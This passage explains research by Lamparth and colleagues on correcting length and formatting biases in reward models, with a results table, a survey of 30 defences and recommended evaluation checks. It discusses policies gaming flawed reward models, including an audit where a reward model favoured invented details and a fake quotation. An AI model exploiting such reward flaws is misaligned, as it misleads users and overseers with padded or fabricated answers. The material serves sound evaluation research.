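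The guide's high scores may be meaningless, because under the Bradley–Terry formula, adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. A pooled correction treats differences between these constants as an effect of length. Subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before fitting avoids this. In the example, the fitted line would then rise by 0.2 points per 100 tokens, and the two answers to each prompt would have equal corrected scores.

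The table gives the correlations among answers to the same prompt for each reward model, before and after local regression. The last column shows how often the AlpacaEval answers chosen after the correction beat those chosen before it, controlling for length.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval correlation | GSM8K correlation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 0.297 → 0.015 | 50.4% |
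| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 0.030 → 0.146 | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 0.022 → 0.112 | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | −0.005 → 0.134 | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | −0.024 → 0.074 | 51.2% |

After the correction, all four newer reward models gave higher scores to shorter answers to the same prompt on AlpacaEval, but to longer ones on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The GSM8K result is probably because harder problems lead to longer answers with lower scores, so the fitted curve slopes downwards and subtracting it adds a bonus for length.

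The effect on the chosen answers was mostly small. Win rates stayed within two points of 50%, and the largest loss was on GSM8K, where accuracy with the AllenAI model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Lamparth and colleagues did not tune the strength of the correction for each reward model or measure other features, so the losses could come from overcorrection or from another fault replacing padding.

Removing the verbosity direction did better on the same-prompt measure, moving the correlation on AlpacaEval towards zero for all five reward models. This method had an advantage because the direction was built from long and short answers to the same prompt. Lamparth is also an author of *One Bias After Another*, though the re-test counts this method's result with the AllenAI model as a failure too.

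A pooled correction can still help when the same-prompt correlation is poor. It raised length-controlled win rates in the DPO experiments of both Huang and colleagues and Shinoda and colleagues, even though the preference pairs came from answers to the same prompt.

### Thirty published defences

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference training. They looked for evidence about both true quality and other spurious features, either from trained policies or from answers selected by best-of-N.

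- In five works, quality fell in at least one setting. For two of them, the evidence comes from the re-test above.
- Twelve works report better quality but don't measure enough other features to rule out substitution.
- The other thirteen don't measure the correction's own effect on quality, or don't separate it from other changes.

None of the 30 meets the standard for a proven success because the evidence is missing, though many of the methods may work well. Some of the twelve measured one or two extra features, such as length or refusals, but none tracked confidence in the trained policy.

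Some classifications are open to dispute. Park and colleagues found no significant loss from their length-regularised DPO, but Lamparth and colleagues calculate that one drop in win rate was significant, from about 56% to about 45% on Reddit summaries with β = 0.05. The drop comes from single training runs, so some of it may reflect chance differences between runs.

### What to measure

The remedy that Lamparth and colleagues propose is to test the answers that the corrected reward model leads to. They recommend several checks.

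- Use the corrected reward model for best-of-N or a short training run, and measure quality with a judge or test that doesn't share the reward model's criteria.
- Measure length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers, along with any other likely faults, such as heavy formatting.
- Repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families.
- Report how widely the scores spread before and after the correction.
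- If quality falls, try weaker versions of the correction.

The spread of the reward scores matters because the best policy depends on exp(r / β), where r is the score and β is the weight of the KL penalty. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling β, so the policy moves less from its starting point. If a correction shrinks the scores, answers may become shorter only because training has become weaker. Accuracy on preference pairs can't be used to detect this, because halving the scores doesn't change any ranking.

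Testing weaker versions of the correction helps identify why quality fell. If removing half of the estimated length effect improves quality but removing all of it reduces quality, the full correction was too strong. If every strength reduces quality, the correction is probably removing something useful.

These checks are still needed when several biases are corrected at once. In two reward models, Shinoda and colleagues suppressed the neurons that tracked length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words copied from the prompt. Overall accuracy on RewardBench rose slightly, but both models became less accurate on pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraphs, even though paragraph count was one of the biases the method was meant to reduce. Shinoda and colleagues suspect that the corrections interfered with each other.

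No list of likely faults will be complete, so even a thorough test can rule out substitution only among the features it measures. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), which found that the reward model used in the GRPO experiment gave higher scores to triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. A language-model judge rated all three unfavourably, and few developers would think to check for the triple spaces.

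### Deciding which changes count as faults

If a policy stops padding and also uses fewer unnecessary headings, Lamparth and colleagues would call the result contaminated because a second spurious feature has changed, even though no new fault has replaced the padding. Related biases can shrink together. When Shinoda and colleagues applied a length penalty to FsfairX, its accuracy rose from 75.6% to 86.6% on pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraphs, and from 71.1% to 77.3% where it had fewer exclamation marks. Reporting the direction of each change would distinguish these improvements from new faults.

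Lamparth and colleagues also prove that measuring the policies before and after a correction is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from how they define the outcome, as a combination of the change in true quality and the changes in spurious features. The result is hard to apply because someone has to decide which features are spurious, and open-ended chat has no direct measure of true quality.

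The choice of measure can determine the conclusion. In the GRPO experiment, accuracy fell by 15 points on open questions but did not fall on multiple-choice questions. If Lamparth and colleagues had used only the multiple-choice test, they would have classified the same policies as cases of neutral substitution.
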